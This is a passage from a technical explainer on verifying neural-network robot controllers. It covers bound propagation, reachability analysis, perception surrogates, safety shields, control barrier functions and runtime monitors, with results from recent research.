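Splitting the range of $x_2$ at zero recovers some of the lost precision. If $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, the sum is at most 0.7 and the difference at most 0.6, so the speed is at most 1.3. If $x_2$ is between −1 and 0, the two bounds swap and their total is the same. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the auditor has proved the limit. Splitting the range into four would lower the bound to 1.25. The true maximum is 1.2, because both ReLUs always receive positive numbers here, so $x_2$ cancels out and the speed is $2x_1$.

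### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. For each neuron, the software keeps two linear functions of the network's inputs, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. For a network $f$ and a set of inputs $X$, the result is

$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for every } x \in X$$

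In the example, the software adds the two formulas, the context cancels, and the bound of 1.2 appears without any splitting.

That bound is exact only because neither ReLU ever receives a negative number. Suppose the hand may instead be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 metres away. The number $v$ inside each ReLU then lies between $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.7$, and ReLU has a kink at zero that a straight line can't follow. The software uses the line that joins the two ends of the curve as an upper bound:

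$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l} = 0.875\,(v + 0.1)$$

Adding the two lines gives $0.875\,(2x_1 + 0.2)$, which is at most 1.225. Intervals would still give a bound of 1.4, and the true maximum is still 1.2. The slack of 0.025 is harmless here, but in a deep network the slack from one layer widens the ranges in the next.

### Branch and bound

The software can remove the slack by handling each combination of positive and negative ReLU inputs separately. If both inputs are positive, the speed is $2x_1$, which is at most 1.2. If only one is positive, the speed is at most 0.7, and if neither is, it is zero. The maximum over all the cases is exactly 1.2.

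Branch and bound combines case splitting with linear relaxations. The software first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these don't settle whether the limit holds, it either divides the range of one input in two or treats the positive and negative cases of one neuron separately. It then computes new bounds for each part, and continues until every part passes or it finds an input that breaks the limit. GPUs can process many parts at once.

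The number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign is undecided, so 64 such neurons allow up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases. The software usually has to check only a small fraction of them, because a single bound can settle many cases at once. But the problem is NP-complete in general, as Corsi, Kim and Fox point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), which proposes verifying only a small part of a robot's controller. This means that a counterexample is quick to check by running the network, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, without taking impractically long on some large networks.

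Practical progress has still been fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on the same kind of hardware. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) summarises a talk that one of the organisers, Taylor Johnson, gave at a meeting of experts in March 2026. Johnson said that current methods can analyse networks with around 100 million parameters, but that the field has worked mostly on image classifiers and should turn to other networks, including VLA models. An image classifier gives one answer per image, and that answer does not change the next image.

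### Reachable sets in the closed loop

To prove that the arm never hits the hand, the auditor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter. Forward analysis starts from the initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe for that many steps. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them. Manganaris and colleagues explain that forward analysis suits a given set of initial states, while backward analysis identifies the states from which the robot is safe.

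Both methods normally compute sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess can grow at every step. Take the joint without its delay, which gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and removes 40% of its error each time:

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - 0.1 \times 4\,e_n = 0.6\,e_n$$

If the error starts between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, it lies between −0.06 and 0.06 after one step. But if the software bounds the error and the correction separately, it allows for an error of 0.1 combined with a correction of 0.04 in the wrong direction, so its bound after one step is 0.14. After ten steps the bound is 2.9 radians, although the real error is below a thousandth of a radian. A linear formula in terms of the starting error avoids this, for the same reason that it cancelled the context in the speed example.

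The shape of the sets also matters. Suppose the software encloses the states in a square box with sides parallel to the axes, and the states rotate by 45 degrees at each step. Each new box must contain the rotated old one, so its area doubles. After ten steps, the box has 1,024 times its original area, even if the true set never grows. A Lyapunov function avoids this build-up, called the wrapping effect, because the verifier has to check only one step, but someone must first find the function.

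*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole loop. Its software, CLIPPER, joins all the time steps into one long computation and encloses the machine's nonlinear equations between linear functions, much as is done for ReLU. It can then split the states at intermediate steps as well as the starting states. Splitting both made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states into the same number of parts.

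CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a yearly competition and compared with five other tools. The table compares CLIPPER on six of the problems with CORA, the tool that came closest to it.

| Problem | State dimensions | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no result |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
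| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result |

CLIPPER uses axis-aligned boxes, which probably explains why it is slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle steers. None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or docking problems. The docking problem has only four state variables, so a problem with few variables can still be hard to verify.

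Of the problems CLIPPER solved, four have specifications that the controllers violate, and for these it computed the reachable sets. It certified six of the eight problems whose specifications hold. All of these controllers receive the state directly as numbers, without a camera.

### Replacing the camera with a model

For a controller that acts on images, the auditor also needs to know which images could appear in each state. A perception surrogate is a model $g(s, z)$ that generates these images from the state $s$ and latent variables $z$, extra inputs that represent whatever else can change the image. The software can then propagate bounds through the surrogate, the controller and the machine's equations as if they were one network.

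In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues study a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. Another uses this estimate and the car's true speed to choose a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1, twenty times a second:

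$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.05\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u_t)$$

The car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. It slows down even without braking, so it always stops within the 11.9 seconds that the proof covers. To be safe, it must stop before the distance reaches zero.

Earlier work used a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the surrogate. A GAN learns to turn random numbers, called latent variables, into realistic images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so if a proof covers all values between −0.01 and 0.01, an auditor can't tell which weather or lighting that includes. Akinwande and colleagues designed a surrogate whose latent variables are physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, between 0 and 90 degrees.

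Their surrogate expands the state into a small grid of features and enlarges it in three stages to a full image. The latent variables enter only through

$$h' = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z)$$

where $h$ is a layer of the image, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$. The formula rescales and shifts each layer as a whole, which keeps the positions of objects tied to the state and leaves brightness and colour to the sun. The researchers chose every other operation from the kinds that standard verifiers can already bound. They trained the surrogate on images from a driving simulator, recorded together with the true distance, speed and sun height. It has 28,591 parameters, and training took about 30 seconds on one GPU.

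### Proving that the car stops

To verify the car, the researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. They first looked for failures, which takes the least computation, by simulating 5,000 random starts in each cell. If any of these ended in a collision, they counted the whole cell as unsafe.

For the remaining cells, forward analysis bounds the possible images, braking commands and next states at every step. If the bounds are too loose, the software adjusts the slopes of the linear relaxations and divides the cell into up to 36 smaller ones, or 144 for three cells of the grayscale version. The original cell passes only if all the smaller ones pass. The software can also bound several time steps together to preserve the dependencies between them, and it can work backwards from a collision to check whether the states reached partway through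 the run could lead to it.

| Surrogate | Procedure | Cells proved safe | Cells found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New surrogate, colour | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grayscale version, the new procedure settled the 38% of starting states that the earlier one had left open. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, while bounding several steps together proved only three, and the researchers don't yet know why. On the colour version, which had no previously reported results, they have resolved over 80% of the cells. Nearly all of the rest are still unanalysed, and the researchers estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

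The resolved cells include those found unsafe. The software has proved that the car stops in time from 65% of the starting cells in the grayscale version and 47% in the colour version. The unsafe cells are unsafe mostly because the car can't brake hard enough. At full braking it slows by 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. At that deceleration, the car will collide from about 32% of the starting states whatever the controller does.

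### How far the proof applies to a real camera

The proof concerns the images that the surrogate generates. It would carry over to the real car if, in every state and under all real conditions $\xi$, the image $h(s,\xi)$ from the real camera were one of the surrogate's images:

$$h(s,\xi) \in \{\, g(s,z) : z \in Z \,\}$$

The colour surrogate only approximates the camera, which was itself simulated. On new images from the same simulator, the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 12% of the range from black to white, and its structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, is 0.82. The GAN behind the fully resolved grayscale version scores only 0.45, so that result covers more of the starting states but is probably weaker evidence about a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera.

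A weaker condition would be enough. The images may differ as long as the braking command for the real image falls within the range the proof allows in that state. An auditor could check this on recorded drives, but the evidence would be statistical. The researchers set aside 50 simulated drives for evaluation. Even if every command in those drives had stayed within the allowed range, the formula for clean trials would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of such drives with a violation.

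The proof also covers only variations that the latent variables represent, which do not include rain, fog or a dirty lens. However, it allows the sun's height to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so it covers sudden lighting changes that would rarely occur on a real drive. The software computes its bounds with limited numerical precision, and the researchers do not claim that the proof accounts for rounding errors.

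A surrogate for the kitchen table would need variables for the shape and position of every cup, the pose of the person's fingers, their sleeves and the lamp above them. Leaving one out makes the proof easier but less relevant. For example, if the surrogate never produces images of gloved hands, a proof that the arm avoids hands doesn't cover what it does when someone puts on oven gloves.

### Why large generative controllers are out of reach

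According to Zheng and colleagues, the experts who met in March 2026 agreed that full formal verification of realistic machine-learning systems is still out of reach. The table compares π0.7 with the largest controllers in the braking study, counting both the part that reads the image and the part that sets the brakes.

| | Braking controller | Braking controller with attention | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
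| Parameters | 0.22 million | 1.85 million | 4.9 billion |
| Numbers from cameras per look | 3,072 | 3,072 | 2.4 million |
| Output | one braking command | one braking command | 50 commands for each joint |
| Closed-loop proof | 4,677 cells | 10 cells | none |

The version with attention took about one GPU-hour per verified cell. π0.7 has roughly 2,600 times as many parameters. If the time grew only in proportion, which is optimistic, verifying one cell would take one GPU more than three months. The number of cells would be an even bigger problem. Dividing each of the car's two state variables into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells, and doing the same for the arm's 14 variables gives 10²⁸.

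Johnson suggests starting with fully open language models of 135 million to 1 billion parameters, and notes that industry is moving toward smaller, specialised models. That trend could bring some language models within range of the tools, but a small VLA model would still contain operations that are hard to bound.

Attention makes limits on a network's output harder to prove. In a transformer, each token draws information from the other tokens. The network computes a weight for every pair of tokens and multiplies it by a vector of values. The weight and the vector both depend on the input, and bounding their product with intervals loses the connection between them. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are always equal and range from −1 to 1, their product is never negative, but interval bounds allow values as low as −1. Akinwande and colleagues compared two image networks of similar size. In 10 GPU-hours,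 they verified 120 cells for the network without attention and 55 for the one with it.

Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. Many transformers divide each layer's values by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. Suppose one value always equals the standard deviation, and both range from 0.5 to 1.5. The normalised value is always 1, but bounding the value and the standard deviation separately gives a range of 0.33 to 3. Batch normalisation is easier to analyse because it divides by a constant after training, which is why the braking surrogate uses it.

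Generative controllers add random noise, so a proof that covers every draw has to treat the noise as extra inputs. In the earlier example, these are 400 random numbers per chunk, and halving the range of each would split the input space into about 10¹²⁰ parts.

The noise also causes a problem that tighter arithmetic cannot solve. Suppose some draws send the arm to the left of the person's hand and others to the right, and every path is safe. Any box that contains both kinds of path also contains a path through the hand. The proof therefore fails even though the controller never makes contact, unless the software separates the draws that lead left from those that lead right.

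Repeated refinement of the noise then amplifies whatever uncertainty exists. If the bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, an input error of 0.01 becomes, after ten steps,

$$0.01 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 0.58$$

If commands range from −1 to 1, this bound is more than a quarter of the range. The real error may well shrink during the ten steps, since the controller is moving toward actions like those it learned. With the five steps that π0.7 takes, the bound would be 0.08, but the factor is unlikely to be as low as 1.5 for a network of this size.

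### A flow-matching controller made easier to verify

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, studied a small flow-matching controller that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. They propagated bounds through the controller to find how much its commands can change if the camera shifts by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in each direction.

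Most of the obstacles to the calculation had to be removed first. The calculation leaves out the network that reads the image and starts from the 32 numbers into which that network compresses each image. The controller uses batch normalisation instead of the usual normalisation layers, and ReLU instead of smooth activation functions. It starts its flow from those 32 numbers instead of random noise, and it takes only one refinement step.

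The bounds were still loose. A gradient search for the worst case finds a deviation that the controller can actually produce, so the true maximum lies between that deviation and the computed bound. For controllers trained in the usual ways, the bound was typically more than 500 times the worst deviation the search found. Huang and colleagues then added the width of the bound to the training objective, which made the network easier to verify and reduced the ratio to about 16. At that ratio, if the search finds a shift of 1 millimetre, the auditor can say only that the true maximum is between 1 and about 16 millimetres.

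Even this bound applies only after the camera image has been reduced to 32 numbers. It covers every change in those numbers within a set estimated from sampled images, but nobody has proved that every small camera shift produces a change within that set. In one of the three training runs, the change fell outside the set in 24% of the test episodes.

### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Given these obstacles, Manganaris and colleagues propose in their February 2026 survey that researchers deliberately accept weaker guarantees. They expect practical methods to give up some certainty in order to handle larger networks and rely on fewer assumptions about the environment. They argue that full certainty about the future is almost never possible outside a controlled setting. For long tasks, they consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods the most feasible option.

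Huang and colleagues, for example, obtained their final result by running the controller on 200 starting scenes, each with one random camera shift, and recording the largest change in its commands for each scene. They used the second-largest of the 200 values as the limit. For a new scene and shift from the same distribution, the change has at least a 99% probability of staying within this limit, averaged over possible sets of 200 scenes and shifts. Training for tight bounds lowered the limit from 0.19 to 0.11, in the units of the robot's commands. This calculation uses only the controller's outputs, so it would work just as well for a network with billions of parameters. But the limit applies only to how much the commands change, and even a small change could bring the gripper into contact with a person's hand.

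*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to reachable sets. Its method learns from sampled runs and constructs a set $\hat R_k$ for each time step $k$ such that

$$P\big(\text{for every } k:\; P(x_k \notin \hat R_k) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The inner probability is the chance that a new run lies outside the set at step $k$, and the outer probability accounts for the chance that the sets were built from an unrepresentative sample. Because $\alpha$ applies to each step separately, up to half of all runs could leave the sets at some point with $\alpha$ = 1% and 50 steps.

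The survey also describes a method that combines sample runs with a limit on how quickly the outcome can change between them. Suppose the gripper's closest approach to the hand changes by at most 2 centimetres for each centimetre that the hand's starting position moves. If the gripper stays at least 5 centimetres farther away than required in one run, it will also keep the required distance for every starting position within 2.5 centimetres of the one tested, including positions that nobody tried. But the limit on the rate of change usually comes from samples too, and it fails where a tiny movement of the hand makes the arm switch from one side to the other.

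Researchers have also trained networks to approximate Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats control as a game between the robot and the worst possible disturbance. This approach would suit a robot near a person who might reach in any direction. The exact method calculates a value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, it needs 10,000 values for the car, which has two dimensions, and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor with 12. A trained network avoids the grid, but its values are approximations, so an auditor who wants a proof must verify that network as well.

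Probabilistic methods can therefore handle controllers that bound propagation cannot. However, they depend on the same conditions as the failure rates from trials, and they need just as many runs to rule out rare events.

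## Putting the guarantee in a small part that can be checked

Verification tools can handle a short formula or a network with a few dozen neurons, but not π0.7. An engineer can therefore leave the large network opaque and pass its output through a small component that limits what the robot does. The auditor then has to check only that component and whatever it relies on.

### Giving a small network the final decision

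Corsi and colleagues built a framework called FEARL on this idea. A large network, the Controller, turns the camera image and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each kept between −1 and 1. A second network, the Safety module, chooses the action based on this vector and readings from separate safety sensors. The Safety module has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 2,000 parameters in the indoor version.

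In that version, a wheeled robot drives to a goal among obstacles. Its safety sensor is a lidar that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along 11 rays, spread over the half-circle in front of it. At each step the robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward about 6 centimetres. One of its five safety rules is

$$s_5, s_6, s_7 \le 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action} \ne \text{forward} \qquad \text{for every context } z \in [-1,1]^{12}$$

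where $s_i$ is the distance along ray $i$ in metres. Because the rule must hold for every possible context, it doesn't matter what the Controller has misperceived or hallucinated.

Before the robot is switched on, a program called ε-ProVe divides the Safety module's inputs into boxes and certifies those in which the module obeys the rules. The robot executes the module's action directly if the input is certified; otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The table shows simulation results in percent.

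| Task | Inputs certified | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Indoor, SmolVLA as Controller | 91.2 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 2.7 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 0.74 |

Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. With the shield on, the robots broke no rules in any of the four tests. Corsi and colleagues also ran an indoor version on a real robot for 18 episodes. The robot collided in 27.8% of episodes with the shield off and in none with it on. Its success rate was 61.1% in both cases. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as 15%.

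The shield usually reduced performance only slightly, but with SmolVLA, a small VLA model, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. More of this version's inputs were certified than in the other indoor version, whose success rate fell by less than two points. Corsi and colleagues attribute the generally small losses to a bound they proved on the lost reward. But for a 500-step episode with 8.8% of inputs uncertified, that bound allows a loss of at least 44 times the maximum reward, so it can't explain why the losses were small.

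### What the certificate covers

ε-ProVe judges each box from a sample of points, so a certified box can still contain inputs for which the Safety module breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues bound the share of steps on which this happens:

$$\beta \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the certified share of all inputs, and $\rho$ is the largest share of the certified inputs that may be wrongly certified. The peak occupancy density $\bar d$ measures how much more often the robot encounters its most common inputs than it would if all inputs were equally common. With $\rho = 0.001$, $\mu = 0.9$ and $\bar d = 50$, the bound is

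$$0.001 \times 50 \times 0.9 = 4.5\%$$

At four steps a second, that allows about one violation every six seconds. Corsi and colleagues aimed for $\rho = 0.005$, which raises the bound to 22.5%.

Even a density of 50 is low for a robot with 11 distance readings. If each reading always stays within one half of its range, the density is at least $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, so the bound exceeds 100%. The real violation rate is probably far below the bound, since the robots rarely broke a rule even without the shield, but the proposition doesn't show that.

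An auditor could remove this gap by keeping the shield always on, so that no error in the certificate could let a forbidden action through. Comparing 11 distances with five rules takes a computer almost no time. The certificate would still help estimate how often the shield has to intervene. Corsi and colleagues skip the shield for certified inputs because finding a safe replacement can be slow when actions are continuous and there are many constraints.

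A robot can also obey the rules and still hit something. Read literally, the rule above applies only if all three rays are blocked. At 0.2 metres, that takes an obstacle about 12 centimetres wide, so a table leg would not trigger it. The rules also don't account for movement, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres during one of the robot's quarter-second steps.

The sensor readings can be wrong too. On the real robot, the software averages each distance over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If a foot appears 0.1 metres away where the path had been clear for 3 metres, a five-scan average drops below 0.2 metres only when all five scans show the foot, almost half a second later. When a ray returns no valid reading, the software treats the path as clear for 3 metres. Glass and shiny surfaces can cause invalid readings, so the robot could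 drive into a glass door without the Safety module breaking any rule.

None of these robots had to handle objects. The SmolVLA version also discards the part of the VLA model that normally generates motions. Doing the same to π0.7 would replace its 860-million-parameter action expert with a network of about 2,000 parameters. A network that small could hardly take a cup from between someone's fingers. For the arm at the kitchen table, it seems more practical to keep the large network's commands and correct the dangerous ones.

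### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. To keep the gripper at least 0.2 metres from a hand, an engineer can use $h = d - 0.2$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The shield then requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

so $h$ may shrink only in proportion to its current value. If the hand is still, this limits the gripper's approach speed to $\alpha(d - 0.2)$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a measured distance of 0.5 metres, the limit is

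$$2 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.6 \text{ m/s}$$

At 0.3 metres the maximum approach speed is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres the gripper must stop approaching. If the inequality always holds, $h$ never becomes negative, so, as with a Lyapunov function, nobody has to calculate the whole path.

This proof depends on the distance being measured accurately. If the shield measures 0.5 metres when the hand is 0.35 metres away, the speed limit should be 0.3 metres per second, but the shield allows twice that. If the error stays at 0.15 metres, the gripper can come within 5 centimetres of the hand. An auditor who could prove that the error never exceeds 0.15 metres could correct for it by raising the safe distance to 0.35 metres.

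Old measurements cause a similar problem. If the gripper kept moving at 0.6 metres per second for 0.74 seconds, the age that images can reach in π0.7's loop, it would end up less than 6 centimetres from the hand. The shield therefore needs more recent measurements than the network does. The problem is harder when the hand is moving. If the hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second from half a metre away, the inequality requires the gripper to retreat at 1 metre per second, which the arm may be unable to do.

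Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attached such a shield, called AEGIS, to π0.5. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and software fits an ellipsoid around it using depth measurements. The shield then solves

$$\min_u\; \lVert u - u_{VLA}\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

which gives the command closest to the network's own command $u_{VLA}$ that satisfies the inequality. If that command is already safe, the shield leaves it alone. In simulation, Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

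They also prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified it correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. But to remove outliers, their software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre before it fits the ellipsoid. If the obstacle is a hand, those points could be the fingertips. The theorem also doesn't cover the forearm, or any obstacle the vision-language model didn't select.

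*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to cover the wrist and forearm and to track a moving obstacle. Episodes with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27% in simulation, and from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16 on a real arm. The shield calculates a correction in about 2 milliseconds, so its speed is not a limitation.

These collisions are consistent with the proof, because the real system does not meet its assumptions. The software estimates the obstacle's shape from images, approximates how the forearm will move, and updates the obstacle's position only every quarter of a second. The simulated obstacles moved at 5 centimetres per second, so they travelled just over 1 centimetre between updates, whereas a hand reaching at 2 metres per second would travel 50 centimetres. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result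 rather than a guarantee.

### Constraining actions as the network generates them

A shield corrects a finished command and may push the robot away from what the network was planning. Constrained decoding instead applies the rule while the command is being generated. This is easiest for models that generate movements as tokens. Suppose one of OpenVLA's tokens sets a speed between −1 and 1, with 256 possible values, and the auditor wants to limit the speed to 0.25 in either direction. The software sets the probability of all but the middle 64 values to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. The network then can't produce a faster command, whatever its parameters are.

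Rules about sequences are harder to enforce because a token can be acceptable now but make the rule impossible to satisfy later. For robot plans written by a language model, *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) handles this by representing the rule as a small state machine that tracks the plan token by token. It gives zero probability to any token that would make a valid plan impossible. For example, a rule can prevent a plan from ending while the drawer is still open. The constraint can also improve performance. With it, a language model of 8 billion parameters outperformed every model on a leaderboard for household action sequences, including one more than eight times its size.

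The guarantee applies only to the text of the plan. "Put the cup on the tray" is a valid step whether or not somebody's hand is in the way. To constrain the motion, the software has to predict where each command will take the arm and what will be there.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while a flow-matching controller is still refining a sequence of actions. The arm avoided collisions in 82.81% of simulated episodes and completed 81.62% of its tasks. This was better than correcting single actions afterwards, but the arm still hit an obstacle in about one episode in six.

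*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changes the probabilities of actions as little as possible while reaching a chosen level of compliance with a rule in signal temporal logic. Suppose 80% of the chunks a network generates satisfy the rule, and the auditor wants 99%. The software can multiply the probability of every compliant chunk by 99/80 and that of every other chunk by 1/20. The compliant chunks keep their relative probabilities. But the software has to determine which chunks comply, and a wrong prediction about the hand makes the 99% figure wrong.

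### Safety filters in a learned latent space

A command can be harmless now and still lead to a state from which no command is safe. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) is named after this problem. If someone tilts a full teapot too quickly, it may be too late to prevent a spill by tilting it back, even though nothing has spilled yet. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers such cases, but it requires equations that describe how the tea moves.

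*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces the equations with a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state $z$, here 544 numbers, and a network $f$ predicts the next latent state after an action $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled examples, is negative when the robot has failed, for example by spilling. The safety value is then

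$$V(z) = \min\Big(\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

$V$ is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available sequence of actions leads to failure. For the teapot that can no longer be saved, $\ell$ is still positive but $V$ is negative. *AnySafe* (2025) defines a latent safety filter as this value combined with a second controller that steers away from failure. The filter hands control to the second controller when $V$ gets too low. *AnySafe* also lets a user specify at runtime what the robot should avoid by supplying an image of it.

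Unlike a barrier around a hand, these filters can deal with harms that nobody knows how to express as a distance, but they come without a proof of safety. $V$ can't be calculated exactly in 544 dimensions, so another network approximates it. The encoder, the predictions and the classifier are also learned, and each can be wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows one way this happens. A world model's training data had no examples of a robot entering a particular failure region. When the researchers used the model to predict that motion, it predicted that the robot would jump out of the region to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions will classify a dangerous action as safe.

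Even perfect predictions in the latent space would not guarantee safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically apply to the real system, because the filter has only the information that the encoder kept. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a crumpled tea towel and to a hand in an oven glove, the filter must either keep the arm away from both, which is too cautious, or let the arm push both aside.

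### Monitors that predict failure

Some runtime monitors don't calculate a safe action at all. They learn from past runs what trouble looks like. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, turned π0.5's linear probe for task progress into an alarm. The monitor compares the probe's estimate of the remaining share of the task, $\hat\zeta$, with the share that would remain in an average successful run of length $\mu_T$:

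$$\text{score} = \hat\zeta - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If clearing the table usually takes 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20. If the probe reads 0.8 instead of 0.5, the score is the difference, 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold. The monitor needs no examples of failure and adds about 0.03 milliseconds of computation.

With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs, the monitor caught 19% of the failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. On a real arm, the average AUROC was 0.78. For pouring coffee beans it was 0.26, far worse than guessing, perhaps because a few spilled beans barely change the image. These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 runs per task.

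The larger safety problem is that the monitor checks whether the task is on schedule, so it would not raise an alarm if the arm struck a hand and kept clearing cups at the usual pace.

An alarm also has to come while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restarted simulated OpenVLA runs from saved moments to find the point after which the robot almost never recovered. With a strict threshold, their monitor caught 33% of failures before that point and raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs. With a loose threshold, it caught 88% in time but raised false alarms in 64% of successful runs.

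Other monitors judge an action before the robot executes it. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reject bad action chunks. When it rejects one, the controller generates a new one, up to five attempts. In tests on recorded chunks, the network passed 2% of the bad ones and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. Across four sets of simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate of a VLA model from 30.79% to 37.62%, while the time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

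Here "bad" means a low score from another learned network that estimates future reward, with a penalty for collisions and dropped objects. The monitor is off for the first 20 steps. If it rejects all five attempts, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted score. So if every path the network proposes goes through the person's hand, the arm will still take one.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the robot also always executes something. A small network picks the more promising of two action chunks, which raised the success rate on three real tasks from 44.7% to 67.3% and added about 5% to the time per query in simulation. The researchers also tried large vision-language models as judges, but GPT-6 took about seven seconds per decision and did not achieve a higher success rate.

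On the evidence so far, learned monitors make robots more capable but don't put a limit on harm. Robots with proof-based shields also collide, as the real arm did in 3 of 16 episodes, but a shield's failures must come from a broken assumption. An auditor can list the assumptions and test each one, for example by measuring how far off the hand's position can be. A learned monitor has no such list, so an auditor has to estimate its failure rate from trials, with all their limits.

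An engineer could try to add a detector that recognises unfamiliar situations and stops the robot. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, explained in a comment on the LessWrong post *proveably safe self driving cars* that such detectors depend on a representation that separates the unknown from the known. Standard methods can find the unknown if the representation does this, but he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. He concludes that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved".

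For the arm, an oven glove may produce nearly the same activations as a tea towel, in which case the detector will find nothing unusual. Dietterich still supports the work, and suggests calling it provable safety "modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. FEARL's rules hold for every context, so they need no assumption about the Controller's representation. They depend instead on the lidar, which is much easier to test but cannot recognise a hand.

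### The argument for modular guardrails, and the costs

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on large models need several separate guardrails in open-ended settings. Training a model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour, but catastrophic failures are rare in training data, and when training fails, nothing checks the model's decision before it reaches the motors. A collision filter misses dangers that depend on meaning, while a language model that recognises them cannot reliably prevent collisions.

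One proposal is to place monitors throughout the system that feed two gates. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate enforces physical limits on the commands. Engineers could verify and update each part separately, and no command could bypass the gates.

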